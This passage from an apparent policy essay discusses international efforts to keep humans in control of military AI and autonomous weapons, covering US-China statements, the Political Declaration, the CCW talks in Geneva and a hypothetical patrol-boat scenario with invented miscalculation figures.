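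China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. This covers far more than weapons, but the account does not mention military decisions, and it presents the call as Xi's proposal rather than an agreement between the two presidents.

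VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) also notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work in practice. The Lima promise was narrower, but both governments put it in writing.

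A vague promise could even make a misreading more likely. In the invented calculation for the strait, some doubt about whether A's boats needed a person's approval was enough to stop B's leaders from retaliating. If A's president had announced that humans are always involved, that doubt might have disappeared even though the boats had not changed.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. He also noted a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a conflict. The two governments could work through a few such scenarios together. Even a case as simple as A's patrol boat would quickly show whether they mean the same thing by "human involvement".

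### Testing and responsible use

Common testing standards would be meant to prevent faulty shots. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that states could publish how they test military AI without revealing what particular weapons can do, or could agree on international standards, though nobody could enforce these. They also point out that a rival that learned to test its weapons better would have better weapons, so a state must decide whether an enemy's unreliable weapons or its reliable ones are the greater danger.

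Reliable machines are probably safer as far as miscalculation is concerned, because they start fewer incidents, although each remaining error would look more deliberate.

The United States published the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and launched a revised version with other governments that November. Endorsing states say they will test military AI throughout its service life, train the people who use it and have senior officials oversee the uses with the gravest consequences. They should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version included a provision on human control of nuclear weapons, but the revision dropped it.

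The declaration has no legal force. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but not China or Russia. It therefore does more to align allies than to keep rivals from misreading each other.

The United States and China have also stopped endorsing the documents produced by a series of international summits on responsible military AI. Both were among the roughly 60 states that endorsed a short call to action at The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, 61 states endorsed a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed its principles on human responsibility, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing. The 35 included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

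### Data shared among allies

NATO has long had common technical standards for IFF, for the data links that carry radar tracks between ships and aircraft, and for controlling drones. With compatible equipment, C's aircraft could have sent A its recording of the fishing vessel, but the crew would still have needed permission from their capital. No public NATO standard is known to require allies to tell one another, in machine-readable form, which of their uncrewed systems may fire without human approval.

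A modest baseline could let crews share a few urgent facts without asking permission first, such as the positions of friendly and civilian craft and whether a nearby weapon is free to fire. Most of this information would be of little use to a spy an hour later. Sharing it would have protected C's aircraft from A's second patrol boat, and might have helped A to recognise why B's boat had turned. B's staff would have learned nothing from it unless A or C had also arranged a way to warn them.

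### The Geneva talks

A treaty on autonomous weapons would be the most ambitious common baseline. Governments have discussed the subject for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a few opponents can block a proposal that most members support.

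In 2023 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked a group of government experts to work out the elements of an instrument. They left open whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair presented a draft and kept revising it. In September 2025, 42 states called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

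At the convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, the members gave the experts another two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 the experts are supposed to recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. The mandate says "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

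#### What governments wanted

The United States had proposed five more years of work on a nonbinding instrument. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) summarises its working paper of 4 November. The United States argued that states could adopt and update nonbinding rules more quickly, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for the countries that ratified it. It also argued that autonomous functions can help militaries comply with the law and reduce the risk to civilians.

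In 2023 American officials had sounded more open to an eventual treaty. Breaking Defense reported a State Department spokesperson as saying that talks would probably fail while governments disagreed so fundamentally. The spokesperson added that experts could develop a formal treaty after clarifying how existing law applies.

Russia and Israel also opposed binding rules. Kommersant's *Россия, США и Израиль выступили против запрета «роботов-убийц»* reports that both countries, like the United States, considered the demands for a restrictive protocol premature and excessive. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a protocol within a year. Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, reports that around 100 countries favoured binding rules on a short timetable and attributes the weaker outcome partly to Russian opposition.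 The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counts 130 supporters of a binding instrument, but its tally includes states that have not said they are ready to negotiate on the experts' draft.

China's position is harder to interpret. It supports a ban on the narrow category of weapons it calls "unacceptable", but abstained in October 2026 when the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for negotiations. The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’* quotes Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations, who describes China's stance as "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

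#### A route through the General Assembly

The October resolution passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it. The United States had supported the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, a milder text that passed by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023.

The UN General Assembly does not need consensus, so supporters could start negotiations there. A group of governments did something similar with cluster munitions, negotiating a ban outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and adopting it in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. An autonomous weapons treaty without those three countries might still protect many civilians. It would do little to keep their militaries from misreading one another, because their rules would differ as much as before.

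### Objections and replies

Verification is difficult because B cannot see the settings of A's software and A can change them after any inspection. Horowitz and Scharre suggest writing rules about outward behaviour, which a rival can observe. This works best for things the boat does every day. Watching the boat reveals much less about how it would behave in a rare emergency, since a boat that normally keeps its distance might still open fire in one.

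Restraint may also put a military at a disadvantage. Before the First World War, a submarine could comply with prize law only by surfacing, which exposed it to attack, and navies abandoned the restriction during the war. Horowitz and Scharre think democracies may take a greater risk by signing a code of conduct, because they are often more likely to keep their agreements.

A rule that applied only in peacetime, and only in particular waters, would restrict navies much less, because they could lift it once a war had started. The hardest period would be the few hours before a possible war, when A's admirals would most want to lift the rule and B's would most fear that A already had.

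A could announce that its boats may fire without an officer's approval while keeping the exact trigger secret. This would correct B's most dangerous belief, that an officer orders every shot. It would also preserve the ambiguity that some governments may believe deters attacks, because B still would not know how close it could safely come to the boats and might stay well away.

The American argument that existing law suffices is stronger for how wars are fought than for how they start. The law of war requires militaries to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. A's patrol boat could tell sailors from fishermen every time and still cause a war by shooting at the sailors.

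The treaty humanitarian groups want might also fail to address this problem. According to Anews, the International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. A's admirals could argue that their boat is predictable enough and that it targets vessels. A rule against firing first in disputed waters would address the incident more directly. It would not need to be legally binding if both navies followed it, because preventing miscalculation depends more on A and B taking part than on the text being a treaty.

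However, a low common baseline risks making dangerous weapons seem legitimate. A government that adopted Bessent's narrowest wording could defend any automated attack by calling it minor. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, writes that some policymakers fear such modest steps will rule out stronger regulation later, while others see them as useful stages towards it. Blanchard urges states to be more open about their positions, because they may agree on more than the public argument over a ban suggests.

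An agreement could state that it sets only a minimum and fix a date for revising it. This would help somewhat, but if revisions required consensus, governments that liked the low baseline could still block them.

### Would publishing the rules be enough?

A could publish its own rules now, without waiting for the Geneva talks or for B. The invented figures used earlier for B's staff give a rough idea of how much this would achieve. As before, B's leaders retaliate when they think an attack is more likely than not. Their starting estimate of the chance that A is attacking is 5% in calm times and 15% in a crisis. The table shows what would happen in a thousand encounters of each kind.

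| | Boat may fire alone, but B thinks a person must approve | Boat may fire alone, and B knows it | A person must approve, and B knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken shots, calm | 95 | 95 | About 10 |
| Retaliation for them | 95 | 0 | About 10 |
| Mistaken shots, crisis | 85 | 85 | About 9 |
| Retaliation for them | 85 | 85 | About 9 |

In calm times, publishing the permissive rule prevents all mistaken retaliation but no mistaken shots. In a crisis, it doesn't prevent the retaliation either, because B's staff still put the chance of an attack at about 61% after a shot. Only the strict rule reduces mistaken retaliation in a crisis.

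Real leaders would not switch so abruptly at 50%, and publication might persuade some of them to telephone first. Publication would also have drawbacks that the table omits, because B might not believe what A published, or might decide to sink such fast-firing boats before they could shoot.

A and B could publish their rules now and agree that, whenever either raises its alert level, every armed boat in the strait must wait for a person's approval before firing. They would have to negotiate this while relations were calm. The agreement would also reverse usual military practice, in which commanders give their forces more freedom to fire as the danger grows.
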